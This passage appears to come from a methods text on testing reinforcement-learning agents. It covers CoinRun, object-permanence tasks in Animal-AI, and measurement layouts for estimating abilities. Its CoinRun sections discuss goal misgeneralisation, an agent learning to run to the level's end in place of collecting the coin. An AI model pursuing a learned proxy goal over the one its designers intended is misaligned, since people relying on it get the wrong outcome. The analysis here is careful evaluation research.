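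Brown and Young did not test any pairs that included an invisible object, but they did record a third outcome, when the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. In a comparison like theirs, accidental contact should usually bring the two objects' shares closer together, which hides the strength of a preference more than its direction. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in other pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, more often than they would be if accident alone drove the choices.

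When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible, some trained agents still reached one in an average of 38 steps, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers asked what algorithm these agents could be using and left the question open.

The agents may have followed a fixed tour. They could see the whole maze and their own position in it, and the mazes had no dead ends. Even without memory, an agent could follow a circuit by always making the same move from the same square, and it would waste fewer steps than a random walk, which often doubles back. The average may also combine two very different results. An agent that found an object in 5 steps in 93% of levels and circled until the 500-step limit in the rest would average about 40. Plotting the agents' paths and the distribution of their episode lengths would test both explanations.

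Whatever the explanation, random movement would be the wrong baseline for these agents. They reach invisible objects more than twice as fast as a random walker does, so a tester who didn't know this could mistake a good search habit for detection of the target.

### Towards the coin, towards the wall, or just right

A baseline can show that an agent ignores the coin, but not what it does instead. The CoinRun agent was trained with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin, heading for the wall and moving right all led to the same place. To find out which of these the agent learned, a tester can change one feature at a time and check whether the agent's behaviour or internal estimates change.

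Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin. They grouped the 950 images by stage of the level because the critic's values rise towards the end, and the higher values of images showing a coin there would otherwise be attributed to the coin rather than the location. They found no discernible difference at any stage, which rules out a large, consistent bonus for seeing the coin. However, a comparison of averages can miss an effect that raises the value of some images and lowers that of others.

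Other evidence about the critic is mixed. The researchers also mapped the pixels where a slight change would most affect its output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin also stood out in some images, and the researchers accept that it may have mattered somewhat. jbkjr and Langosco followed the critic's value estimate through a single episode and thought it plausible, though not certain, that the estimate reacted to the coin. It reacted far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the wall.

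The permeable wall distinguished between the two remaining explanations. An agent whose goal is the wall should stop there or come back after passing through it, while an agent that just moves right should keep going. The actor kept going in all 114 independent trials, so one can be 95% confident that the true rate of exceptions is below about 2.6%. "Move right" therefore describes the actor's behavior better than "go to the wall", but the critic's values peaked just before the wall, which fits "go to the wall" better.

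### A wrong goal or an unrecognised coin

None of this settles whether the agent is indifferent to the coin or fails to recognise it away from its usual place. In either case, the agent would score the same as if the coin were invisible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents CoinRun as a clear example of an agent that learned the goal "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". The experiments support that as a description of where the agent goes, but they are much weaker evidence that it saw the coin and chose not to collect it.

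Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on a fixed coin might not recognise the coin elsewhere, and they would still call its behaviour goal misgeneralization. Their formal definition requires a low test reward and a path that is more probable under a model of a system pursuing some goal than under a model of one with fixed reactions. They applied it in a 20 by 20 gridworld to paths that led to the goal's old position. An agent that couldn't see the goal in its new position would have taken the same paths, and the definition classed them as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999.

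Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if it can be tuned for the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. If it can't, the failure is one of capability. Under this definition, CoinRun would not count as goal misgeneralisation if the agent couldn't quickly learn to recognise the coin.

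*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention, under which an agent intends to get the coin only if it would behave differently when guaranteed the coin anyway. The standard agent would not, so by this test it never intended to get the coin. But an agent that can't recognise a coin would not change its behaviour either, so the test can't distinguish an agent that recognises the coin but doesn't intend to get it from one that can't recognise it.

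jbkjr and Langosco studied the internal features of a CoinRun agent that other researchers had published, and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They found that this agent too ignored moved coins. With the coin in its usual place, one feature of the network seemed to detect coins. With the coin in random places, several features responded to images containing coins, often along with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect the coin regardless of its surroundings.

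Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier study of that agent, pointed out in a comment on their post that a moved coin could lose its influence in two ways. The lower layers of the network might respond to it less, or the upper layers might give that response less weight when estimating value. He thought both probably happened. He had no doubt, however, that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also noted that the published agent had trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun from the one used in the test, which might have affected how well it detected coins.

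The tuning test that Shah and colleagues' definition suggests would help, but a few thousand extra levels could teach an agent to recognise moved coins just as easily as to pursue coins it already recognised. In ACE, for example, the agent found many more coins after 100,000 further steps of training in the new levels, but it could have learned either.

A more informative version would freeze the original network's lower layers and retrain only the upper ones, with the coin placed at random. If the agent quickly learned to collect coins, the lower layers must already have been passing on enough information to locate them, and the original failure would lie in how the upper layers used it. If the agent learned only after the tester unfroze the lower layers, recognition was probably the obstacle. The tester should repeat the procedure with untrained lower layers, because even random layers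 pass on some information about a bright yellow disc.

Better recognition might not be enough in other games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compared ordinary image-based agents with agents that receive a description of the objects in the game, on 15 modified versions of games. Changes of colour had very little effect on the agents with object descriptions, but these agents still failed on most changes to the gameplay. This doesn't establish what went wrong in CoinRun, but it does show that an agent can fail to adapt even when it is told what objects are in the game.

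## Paired tasks with and without an occluder

In a test of object permanence, the agent has to act on a reward that it saw earlier and can no longer see. If it fails, it may have lost track of the reward, or it may lack another skill that the task requires, such as climbing ramps. Paired tasks, which are two versions of a task with the same layout, can separate these explanations. In the test task, the reward goes out of sight before the agent can move, usually behind a wall. In the control task, it stays in view. An agent that passes the control task has the skills that both versions require, so if it fails the test task, the cause must be something that differs between them.

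### From cups and chicks to a simulated arena

Psychologists have studied object permanence in infants for about a century. In one classic test, dating back to Jean Piaget, the experimenter hides an object in a cup and the child has to find it. Voudouris and colleagues mention later versions for several species of primate and four species of parrot. Researchers still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects.

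An experimenter can usually assume that a hungry animal wants the food and can walk to it. Burden and colleagues warn that neither assumption is safe for an artificial agent, so a tester has to check both. Artificial agents are easier subjects in one respect, because anyone who trains one in a simulator can keep a complete record of what it has seen. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a forum post, describes how Justin Wood gets an equally complete record for chicks by hatching them in darkness and raising them among video screens, so that he controls all the light that reaches their eyes.

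Testers can rebuild such experiments in Animal-AI, the simulated laboratory used in several earlier examples. The agent is one unit wide and moves around an arena of 40 by 40 units. It gets a reward for touching a green sphere and a penalty for touching a red "death zone", and either one ends the episode. Testers can freeze the agent at the start while everything else keeps moving, so that it watches the reward disappear before it can act. They can also replace an opaque wall with a transparent one of the same size, or turn out the lights for a chosen number of steps.

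The Animal-AI Olympics used 900 tasks in ten levels, one of which covers object permanence and working memory. That level was hard for every agent Voudouris and colleagues compared, and for children aged 6 to 10. But its tasks have no matching visible versions, so researchers cannot tell from a low score which ability was missing. The O-PIAAGETS battery (Object-Permanence In Animal-AI: Generalisable Test Suites) addresses this by including more than 13,000 tasks that require object permanence and more than 250,000 basic tasks that do not.

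### The three tasks and their visible versions

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used three kinds of task from this battery.

The cup task comes from a set of tests for primates. An experimenter hides a reward under one of three identical cups, and the animal may lift only one. In the Animal-AI version, the agent watches a reward fall into one of three walled areas, then climbs a ramp into the area of its choice. It can't get out again, so its first choice is final. In the control version, the walls are transparent or absent.

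In the grid task, the agent stands at the top of a large ramp and watches the reward fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to go down the ramp and drop into the same hole. The holes are deep enough to hide the reward in the test version and too shallow to hide it in the control version.

The chick task is based on Chiandetti and Vallortigara's (2011) experiments with day-old chicks. A reward rolls from the centre of the arena towards one side while the agent is frozen. In the test version it ends up behind a wall, and in the control version it stays visible. In some tasks, the lights go out while the reward is still equally far from both sides. When they come back on, the reward has disappeared, and the agent has to work out where it went. If the wall on the left is tall and the one on the right is only low, the reward must be on the left.

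### What the tasks rule out together

An agent can solve the cup and grid tasks without understanding that the reward still exists, by going to where it last saw the reward and searching from there. This habit fails after a blackout, because the agent last saw the reward in the middle of the arena.

An agent can also pass many of the chick tasks by going behind the largest wall it can see. This shortcut doesn't help on the two primate tasks, because the three walls in the cup task are equally wide and the grid task has no walls. Voudouris and colleagues pair the chick tasks with the primate tasks because each set controls for a shortcut that works on the other.

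This protection disappears if the tester pools the scores. Burden and colleagues simulated the results of 30 hypothetical agents on a similar selection of tasks. Two agents always went to where they had last seen the reward, which in the chick tasks would take them into a death zone. They still passed 99% and 94% of all tasks, because only 36 of the 586 tasks that required object permanence were chick tasks. The statistical method being tested also indicated that both agents had object permanence.

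An agent could learn both habits, heading for the largest wall if the lights went out and otherwise going to where the reward vanished. Such an agent would pass most tasks of all three kinds. Burden and colleagues define object permanence by behaviour, as acting as though objects continue to exist when the agent can't perceive them, so one could argue that an agent with enough rules like these has it. But the agent may still fail tasks that its rules don't cover. A tester who suspects this combination could add blackout tasks with a wide wall that is too low to hide the reward and a narrower one that is tall enough.

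### Trained agents, simple agents and children

Voudouris and colleagues tested agents on 4,202 tasks. For the cups there were 1,512 test tasks and 432 control tasks, for the grid 192 and 240, and for the chick tasks 126 and 1,454. The rest were basic tasks, such as walking round a wall to a visible reward. (The paper gives 240 of these, but its total and its percentages fit 246.)

The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts a policy directly, so that actions which led to reward become more likely. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of the environment and predicts how it will change. For each algorithm there were five training curricula, with one agent for each:

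- Agent 1 trained on all the basic tasks, for 2 million steps.
- Agent 2 trained on the basic tasks and a sample of 300 control tasks, for 4 million steps.
- Agent 3 trained on the basic tasks and all the control tasks, for 8 million steps.
- Agent 4 trained on the same kinds of task as agent 2 and a sample of 300 test tasks, for 6 million steps.
- Agent 5 trained on the same kinds of task as agent 3 and a sample of 300 test tasks, for 10 million steps.

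Two simpler kinds of agent served as baselines. The random agents moved without regard to what was in front of them. The researchers ran five types, with five random seeds each, and pooled their results. The rule-following agent headed for any reward it could see, moved away from death zones and went round walls, but had no memory of objects it had seen earlier. Voudouris and colleagues decided that an agent would have to beat both baselines to provide robust evidence of object permanence.

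Thirty children aged 4 to 7 also took part. They played 11 basic and control tasks as many times as they liked in a tutorial, and then played 38 test tasks. Three children did not finish.

The percentages of tasks passed were:

| Agent | Grid, control | Grid, test | Cups, control | Cups, test | Chick, control | Chick, test | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.72 | 3.27 | 12.50 | 6.65 | 7.15 | 3.08 | 34.44 |
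| PPO 1 | 28.33 | 0.00 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 11.57 | 0.00 | 75.20 |
| PPO 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.47 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.55 |
| PPO 3 | 36.67 | 0.00 | 6.48 | 0.33 | 12.45 | 1.59 | 37.40 |
| PPO 4 | 3.75 | 4.69 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 10.57 |
| PPO 5 | 4.58 | 3.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 5.28 |
| Dreamer 1 | 44.17 | 3.65 | 4.17 | 2.12 | 12.86 | 6.73 | 80.49 |
| Dreamer 2 | 42.92 | 3.13 | 3.24 | 0.00 | 20.15 | 4.76 | 9.35 |
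| Dreamer 3 | 70.42 | 5.73 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 40.58 | 21.43 | 18.29 |
| Dreamer 4 | 20.83 | 5.73 | 6.48 | 7.01 | 26.62 | 25.40 | 10.98 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.58 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.76 |
| Rule-following | 58.00 | 3.85 | 41.76 | 11.46 | 68.38 | 48.57 | 98.54 |
| Children | 70.83 | 69.18 | 47.22 | 60.78 | 70.83 | 68.18 | 98.61 |

The children passed 73.63% of their tasks overall. Their pass rate rose from 67.91% among the 4-year-olds to 85.96% among the 7-year-olds, but there were only three 7-year-olds. The rule-following agent passed 42.79%, and the best trained agent, Dreamer 3, passed 20.16%. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence, but some parts of the table support that conclusion much better than others.

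### A gap that is informative

On the grid, Dreamer 3 scored 70.42% and the children scored 70.83% when the reward stayed visible. When the reward went out of sight, the children's score barely changed, but Dreamer 3's fell to 5.73%. Dreamer 3 could evidently get down the ramp and reach a hole, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain the lower score.

A drop in score is weaker evidence by itself, because the test version may be harder for reasons unrelated to seeing the reward. The random agents are a check on this because they ignore what they see, so hiding the reward should make no difference to them. Yet their score on the grid fell from 8.72% to 3.27%, and their scores on the cup and chick tasks fell by about half. On the grid, perhaps an agent can get out of a shallow hole and try another, but gets stuck in a deep one.

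What matters, then, is whether hiding the reward hurts one agent more than it hurts another. Statisticians call this an interaction between agent and condition. Percentage points are a poor unit for it here, because the random agents had only 8.72 points to lose. Odds are better. If an agent passes a fraction p of tasks, its odds of passing are p / (1 − p), and its fall is

F = (odds on control tasks) / (odds on test tasks).

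For Dreamer 3 on the grid, the odds are 0.7042 / 0.2958 = 2.38 on the control tasks and 0.0573 / 0.9427 = 0.061 on the test tasks, so F is about 39. F is about 2.8 for the random agents and about 1.1 for the children. Hiding the reward therefore reduced Dreamer 3's odds by a factor about 14 times as large as the factor for the random agents, which don't use their observations.

The paper's significance tests compare each agent with the random agents on one type of task, or compare control and test tasks for one agent. Neither comparison tests the interaction, that is, whether the fall from control to test tasks differs between agents. A significant fall for one agent and a non-significant fall for another don't show that the falls differ, because the second agent may have attempted fewer tasks.

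Dreamer 3's result is also weaker than the table suggests, because its training included all the control tasks and none of the test tasks. Dreamer 1, which trained only on basic tasks and had practised neither version of the grid, provides a fairer comparison. It fell from 44.17% to 3.65%, which gives an F of about 21, or seven times that of the random agents. Practice on the control tasks may have widened Dreamer 3's gap, but can't fully explain it.

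An agent can still fail in this way without forgetting the reward. An agent that gets down to the holes as reliably as Dreamer 3 did, but then picks one at random, should pass between about 6% (if all grids had 12 holes) and 18% (if all had 4) of the tests. Dreamer 3 did no better than that and perhaps worse, so it may often have chosen no hole. An agent that has learned to approach visible rewards might wander when it can't see one, even if it remembers where the reward is. Its path would help show whether this happened. Voudouris and colleagues analysed the agents' paths to see what choices they made, but left those results out of the short paper.

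### Scores too low to fall

The trained agents scored so low on the cup control tasks that their low scores on the test tasks are not further evidence against them. This is called a floor effect. An agent that can hardly ever reach a reward in plain sight would fail the test tasks even if it tracked hidden rewards perfectly. Seven of the ten trained agents passed none or almost none of the test tasks, and the others passed between 2% and 7%. None of the ten passed more than 6.48% of the control tasks, and even the random agents did better than that.

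Dreamer 2 passed 14 of the 432 control tasks and none of the 1,512 test tasks. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only weak evidence about object permanence. Dreamer 3 had practised all the control tasks and still passed only 1.16% of them.

A tester could decide in advance to draw conclusions only from pairs where the agent passes at least half of the control tasks. Of the 30 combinations of trained agent and task in the table, only Dreamer 3 on the grid would qualify. A threshold of 40% would add Dreamer 1 and Dreamer 2 on the grid and Dreamer 3 on the chick task. The study therefore provides much less evidence about what these agents understand than a reader might expect from its thousands of tasks.

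This threshold should apply only to failures. The children passed just 47.22% of the cup control tasks but 60.78% of the test tasks, which they couldn't have passed without the necessary skills. The difference was not statistically significant. Practice may explain why they did better on the harder version, since they had met the control version in the tutorial, while they were still learning the game.

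One remedy for a floor effect is to make both versions easier, with shorter ramps or a longer time limit, until the agent can pass the control task. Another is to record which cup the agent enters as well as whether it passes. An agent that enters a cup in only 20% of episodes, but picks the right one in 90% of those, scores 18%. Its choices are still far better than the 1 in 3 expected from guessing.

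Random agents are also a lower baseline than guessing on the cup task. They passed 6.65% of the test tasks, so if they entered the three cups equally often, they got into any cup in only about 20% of episodes. An agent that could reliably reach a cup but guessed which one would pass about 33%, so beating the random agents doesn't rule out guessing. The children also comfortably beat the 33% expected from guessing, and on the grid, where guessing would succeed at most a quarter of the time, they passed 69.18%.

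The trained agents may have performed at floor level because of how they were trained. Dreamer 1 passed 80.49% of the basic tasks, while Dreamer 3 passed only 18.29%, although it had trained on the same basic tasks and many others. Each curriculum had only one agent, so the difference could be due to either the curriculum or an unlucky random seed. The winner of the Animal-AI Olympics trained for 70 million steps, while these agents trained for at most 10 million. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and curricula they used.

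### Passing without a memory

On the chick test tasks, Dreamer 3 passed 21.43% and Dreamer 4 passed 25.40%, far more than the random agents' 3.08%. Beating the random agents does not show object permanence, because the rule-following agent passed 48.57% with no memory for objects. It goes round any wall it meets, and if the reward happens to be on the other side, it sees the reward and approaches it.

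Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of object permanence. The rule-following agent did much worse on the cup and grid test tasks, at 11.46% and 3.85%, because a wrong choice there is hard or impossible to undo. When the correction for accidental hits uses this agent as the baseline, the children's 68.18% on the chick task becomes (0.6818 − 0.4857) / (1 − 0.4857), or about 38%, while their nearly identical score on the grid becomes about 68%. These figures are approximate because the children played only some of the tasks.

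An agent could score lower than the rule-following agent and still have object permanence. The rule-following agent's programmers gave it reliable rules for approaching rewards and avoiding death zones, which the other agents had to learn. It passed 98.54% of the basic tasks, compared with Dreamer 4's 10.98%. Scoring higher than this baseline would be evidence that an agent has object permanence.

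### When there is no gap

An agent with object permanence should do about as well on the test tasks as on the control tasks, but many agents without it will too. PPO 2 passed 3.47% of the cup control tasks and 3.70% of the test tasks because it was bad at both. An agent that follows a habit unrelated to the reward, such as going behind the largest wall, can also score the same whether or not the reward is visible.

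Dreamer 4's results on the chick tasks don't establish that it keeps track of hidden rewards, because its training included some of the test tasks. It passed 26.62% of the control tasks and 25.40% of the test tasks. Both rates were well above those of the random agents, and the difference between its two rates was not significant. But the researchers tested it on the full set, so some of the 32 chick test tasks it passed may have been ones it had practised, where it could have learned which way to turn without keeping track of anything. Training on test tasks can also remove a gap between control and test scores by teaching an agent what works when the reward is out of sight, such as searching behind walls.

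The similar scores also don't rule out a real difference. If we treat the tasks as independent, the results on the 126 test tasks are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 7. To claim there is no gap, a tester should say beforehand how small a difference would count as none, and use enough tasks to rule out a larger one.

The children's results on the grid are much stronger than Dreamer 4's on the chick task, although both show almost no gap between the two versions of the task. The children scored around 70% on both versions, far above guessing or the memoryless agent on the test version, and had practised only on tasks where the reward stayed visible. However, practice during the tutorial may have made the test tasks somewhat easier, so the small gap may understate the effect of hiding the reward.

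### What else changes when the reward is hidden

An occluder can do more than hide the reward. It can also change the route to the reward, change the rest of the image, or create a situation that the agent never met in training. Any of these could lower an agent's score without affecting its memory. The random agents' results show that this objection to paired tasks is justified here, at least for the route.

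Transparent walls control for the route better than absent ones, because the agent has to go round or over them just as it would opaque walls. O-PIAAGETS uses both controls, and a tester can report the results for each separately. Running random agents on both versions of a task before testing anything else would show whether the routes are equally easy. If their scores differ, the tester can adjust the layout or account for the difference, as in the calculation for Dreamer 3.

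If the control task uses a transparent wall, the two tasks still look different. An opaque wall may fill a large part of a small image with a new colour, and that alone may make an agent trained on pixels perform badly. The tester can put the same opaque wall in the control task, where it doesn't hide the reward. The chick tasks come close to this, since a wall can be present in both versions while the reward rolls out of sight in only one.

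In a simulator, both versions could instead use transparent walls, and the hidden version could stop drawing the reward once it has landed. The two images would then differ only in the reward's own pixels. But the reward would vanish in plain view, so an agent that understands how objects behave might reasonably conclude that it no longer exists, not that it is hidden. Turning the lights out until the agent has chosen would avoid this, although the agent would then have to find its way in the dark.

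Novelty is harder to remove, because an agent that has never seen a reward disappear may fail simply because the event is unfamiliar. As a control, the tester can hide the reward and reveal it again before the agent can move, for example with a blackout that ends with the reward in view. The agent then experiences the same interruption but doesn't need to remember anything. If it still fails, the interruption is probably the cause. The tester can also train the agent with opaque walls of many colours that never hide a reward, so that walls are familiar before the test.

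None of these controls changes only visibility. But they have different weaknesses, so a gap that appears with all of them is much harder to attribute to the route, the image or novelty than a gap that appears with one.

### Language models and robots

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) connected three language models that accept images (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to Animal-AI. Each model wrote short scripts with commands to think, turn by a number of degrees or go a certain distance. The researchers tested the models on 40 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics, four from each level, with three trials per task.

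The models passed some of the simplest tasks but scored close to zero on the later levels, and children aged 6 to 10 did better throughout. At the object-permanence level, each model succeeded only sporadically in 12 trials. Mecattaf and colleagues warn that these results may reflect a floor effect. The models often lined up with a reward and narrowly missed it, and they could write at most 30 scripts per episode. All three models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The study also had no versions of the object-permanence tasks in which the reward stayed visible, and the researchers suggest the O-PIAAGETS tasks as a next step.

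A model in this set-up gets one image after each script finishes, however long the script took. If it turns 180 degrees in one command, it can miss a reward that was 90 degrees to its right. In a cup task, the reward could fall and disappear between two images. The tester would then count the reward as shown and hidden, although no image sent to the model included it. The control task would not reveal this problem, because a reward that stays in view appears in the next image anyway. To avoid it, the tester could send a series of images while the agent is frozen and check that they show the fall.

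*Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) gives the agent four legs with eight joints. In its object-permanence task, food moves behind a wall, and a barrier separates the side with the food from a side with a hole. The food moves faster at higher difficulty levels. The paper reports no results from agents and includes no version in which the food stays visible. Such a matched version would be especially useful because an agent that has to learn to walk is even more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to hidden objects.

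Recent robotics benchmarks also include hidden objects. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) evaluates vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, when objects in the scene block the view. *Where Memory Belongs* (2026) uses RoboMME, a set of sixteen robot-memory tasks in four groups, one of which is called Permanence. Even if the robot watched an object disappear, its score supports a claim about object permanence only if the same robot is also scored with the same objects and movements but with the target left in view. For a robot arm, the visible version could replace an opaque cup with a clear one of the same shape, as long as reflections from the clear cup don't confuse the robot's cameras.

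## Estimating sight, memory and other abilities from many varied tasks

Paired tasks isolate one cause of failure, but an agent that fails to fetch a hidden reward may have several problems, such as weak sight, a short memory and trouble with ramps. A tester could design a pair for each problem, but a single pair gives little idea of how weak an ability is. For example, an agent might keep track of a reward for one second but not for four.

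An alternative is to give the agent hundreds of tasks that differ in many ways, then work out which combination of abilities best explains the pattern of passes and failures. If an agent handles long routes and does well on other memory tasks, but fails when the reward goes behind a wall, the likely problem is a lack of object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. They turned it into a statistical method, the measurement layout, which estimates each ability and how uncertain that estimate is.

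### How a measurement layout works

The method has five steps:

1. Annotate every task with its demands, such as the distance to the reward or the time it spends hidden.
2. Give the agent an unknown ability for each demand, in the same unit as the demand.
3. Link each ability to its demand with a logistic function, which turns ability minus demand into a probability.
4. Multiply these probabilities if the task needs all of the abilities.
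5. Infer the abilities from the agent's results by Bayesian sampling.

The logistic function is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If a₁, a₂ and so on are the agent's abilities and d₁, d₂ and so on are the demands of a task, then

P(pass) = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × …

When an ability equals the demand, its term is σ(0) = 0.5. An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres should therefore nearly always succeed at much shorter distances, succeed half the time at 20 metres, and nearly always fail at much longer distances. Multiplying the terms means a strength can't make up for a weakness, since good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. If one ability could stand in for another, the analyst would add or average the terms instead.

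Here is an example with invented numbers. Agent A has a navigation ability of 7 metres and can track a hidden reward for 3 seconds. Agent B has a navigation ability of 3 metres and can track a hidden reward for 7 seconds. They attempt four kinds of task equally often:

| Task | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 metre away, hidden for 1 second | 88% | 88% |
| Reward 5 metres away, hidden for 1 second | 78% | 12% |
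| Reward 1 metre away, hidden for 5 seconds | 12% | 78% |
| Reward 5 metres away, hidden for 5 seconds | 10% | 10% |
| All tasks | 47% | 47% |

For agent A on the second kind of task, the calculation is σ(7 − 5) × σ(3 − 1) = 0.881 × 0.881 = 0.776. The two agents have the same overall score, but the middle rows show that they fail for different reasons.

In practice the tester knows the demands and the results, and has to work backwards to the abilities. Bayes' rule says that

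P(abilities | results) ∝ P(abilities) × P(results | abilities).

Burden and colleagues start from a P(abilities) that favours no particular value. A program then samples many combinations of abilities, most often those that make the observed results likely. The average of the sampled values is the estimate, and their spread is the uncertainty. If agent A's navigation ability were 3 metres, its many passes at 5 metres would be very unlikely, so the program would rarely sample 3 metres.

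### Sight and navigation in the Animal-AI Olympics

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, without knowing anything about how the entrants worked. They chose 69 tasks in which the agent only has to find a reward and go to it. They annotated each task with the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right or behind, following *Not a Number*, an earlier analysis by Burnell, Burden and colleagues.

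The layout estimated navigation ability from how far an agent could travel to a reward, and visual ability from how small a reward it could get. A reward directly behind the agent was counted as one and a half times its actual distance away. The layout also had one term for a bias towards one side and another for noise, meaning results that the task demands don't explain.

Navigation and visual ability tended to rise and fall together across the entrants, which ranged from an agent that passed 4% of tasks to several that passed 99%. The differences were in the middle of the ranking. AirbrainNM and Juohmaru each passed 54% of tasks, but Juohmaru appeared to navigate better and see worse. Its navigation ability was 2.50, compared with 1.50 for AirbrainNM, and its visual ability was 0.92, compared with 1.32.

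With 69 tasks, the method can suggest that these two agents have different weaknesses despite their equal scores, but the uncertainties are too large to be confident of it. The navigation estimates have standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.08, so if the errors are independent, the difference of 1.00 between them has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The difference in visual ability is no clearer.

Reward size is also an imperfect measure of sight. A small sphere covers fewer pixels but is also harder to hit. An agent that sees small rewards well but steers past them would get a low estimate of visual ability. To separate sight from steering, a tester could keep the sphere the same size and lower the resolution of the agent's image, or run the input check on the tasks with small rewards.

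The researchers also tested predictions by holding back 20% of the tasks, estimating each entrant's abilities from the rest, and predicting its results on the held-back tasks. They repeated this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For entrants that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout beat a forecast based only on the entrant's overall pass rate.

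The layout could hardly have beaten that forecast for the best entrants, which passed 99% of all tasks. In the formula as the paper prints it, the ability scales end at the same values as the demand scales, so even an agent with the highest possible abilities has only a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing a task with the greatest distance and the smallest reward.

### Thirty agents with known abilities

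Nobody knows the true abilities of the Olympics entrants, so estimates of them can't be checked directly. For a second study, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and simulated their results on 2,188 tasks from the O-PIAAGETS battery. Team B designed the layout and tried to work out what each agent was like without seeing Team A's descriptions.

Five of the agents were reference points, such as one that passed every task and one that passed half of the tasks at random. Eleven had object permanence but lacked another ability, such as coping with lava. Twelve succeeded only on certain types of task. The remaining two, which the researchers call fraudsters, were the agents described earlier that always went to where they had last seen the reward.

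Team B's layout had seven abilities: object permanence, memory, sight, navigation on flat ground, and dealing with ramps, platforms and lava. For ramps, platforms and lava, the demand was either present or absent. The lava term, for example, was 1 if the task had no lava, and otherwise it was the agent's lava ability, a number from 0 to 1. The demand on object permanence was the time the reward spent hidden multiplied by the number of places where it could be. (The formula in the paper's appendix uses a fixed 4 seconds instead of the actual time.) If nothing hid the reward, the object permanence term was 1.

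Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. They did best with agents that had object permanence and one other weakness. Five cases show where the method worked and where it didn't:

| Agent | Design | Tasks passed | Notable estimates | Brier score, layout | Brier score, overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Passes 95% of tasks, but 10% of those with lava | 53% | Object permanence 50, lava 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.250 |
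| 17 | Has object permanence but a short memory | 79% | Object permanence 28, memory 2.7 | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| 15 | Goes to where it last saw the reward | 99% | Object permanence 50 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| 19 | Passes only basic and chick tasks | 53% | Object permanence 23, ramps 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.249 |
| 23 | Passes only basic and cup tasks | 51% | Object permanence 33 | 0.012 | 0.250 |

The object permanence scale goes up to about 50 here, and the memory scale up to about 4.8 seconds. The layout clearly succeeded with Agent 6, which failed nearly half of the battery. Its score alone might have led a tester to doubt that it understood hidden objects, but the layout placed its object permanence at the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and attributed the failures to lava.

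To measure accuracy more precisely, the researchers put every ability on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For object permanence it was 0.28, which is not very good. Guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly over the scale, but 0.5 if every agent had either full object permanence or none. For the 13 agents that Team A had built using only features in Team B's layout, the error was 0.13.

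The layout predicted held-out results better than the overall pass rate for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four, and worse for five. However, the overall pass rate is an easy forecast to beat because it gives every task the same probability of success. It misses even simple patterns, such as an agent passing all the cup tasks and failing all the grid tasks.

The known agents also show that the noise estimate is hard to interpret. An agent that passed half of the tasks at random got a noise level of 0.98, but one that passed 10% at random got only 0.11. This happens because the formula mixes the predicted probability with a constant equal to 1 minus the agent's pass rate. For the second agent that constant is 0.9, so a weight of 0.11 is enough to produce a 10% pass rate.

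### What the analyst leaves out

Every estimate depends on the structure the analyst chose. Team B assumed that keeping track of a hidden object requires memory, so they multiplied the object permanence term by the memory term. The assumption is reasonable, but it made the two abilities hard to tell apart. Agent 17 had object permanence and a short memory, but Team B concluded that it was slightly weak in both.

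Leaving a demand out of the layout causes a different kind of error. Agent 8 usually failed when there was a bright green wall, but Team B's layout had no term for wall colour, so the team described the agent as having a slight weakness with lava.

The fraudsters went undetected for a similar reason. Team B's layout did not distinguish the few tasks where their habit failed. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight. Another option is to add a demand for whether the reward has moved since the agent last saw it, and a separate ability to match. The number of other tasks would then matter much less, because twenty straight failures on tasks with this demand would push the estimate of that ability close to zero.

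That would expose these two fraudsters, but not one with a habit nobody had thought of. A measurement layout uses only passes and failures, so it can't distinguish two agents that pass and fail the same tasks for different reasons. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) object more generally that researchers conflate capabilities with observable performance. An object permanence score of 50 summarizes which tasks an agent passes, and it is evidence of understanding only to the extent that the tasks rule out other ways of passing.

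### Demands that vary together

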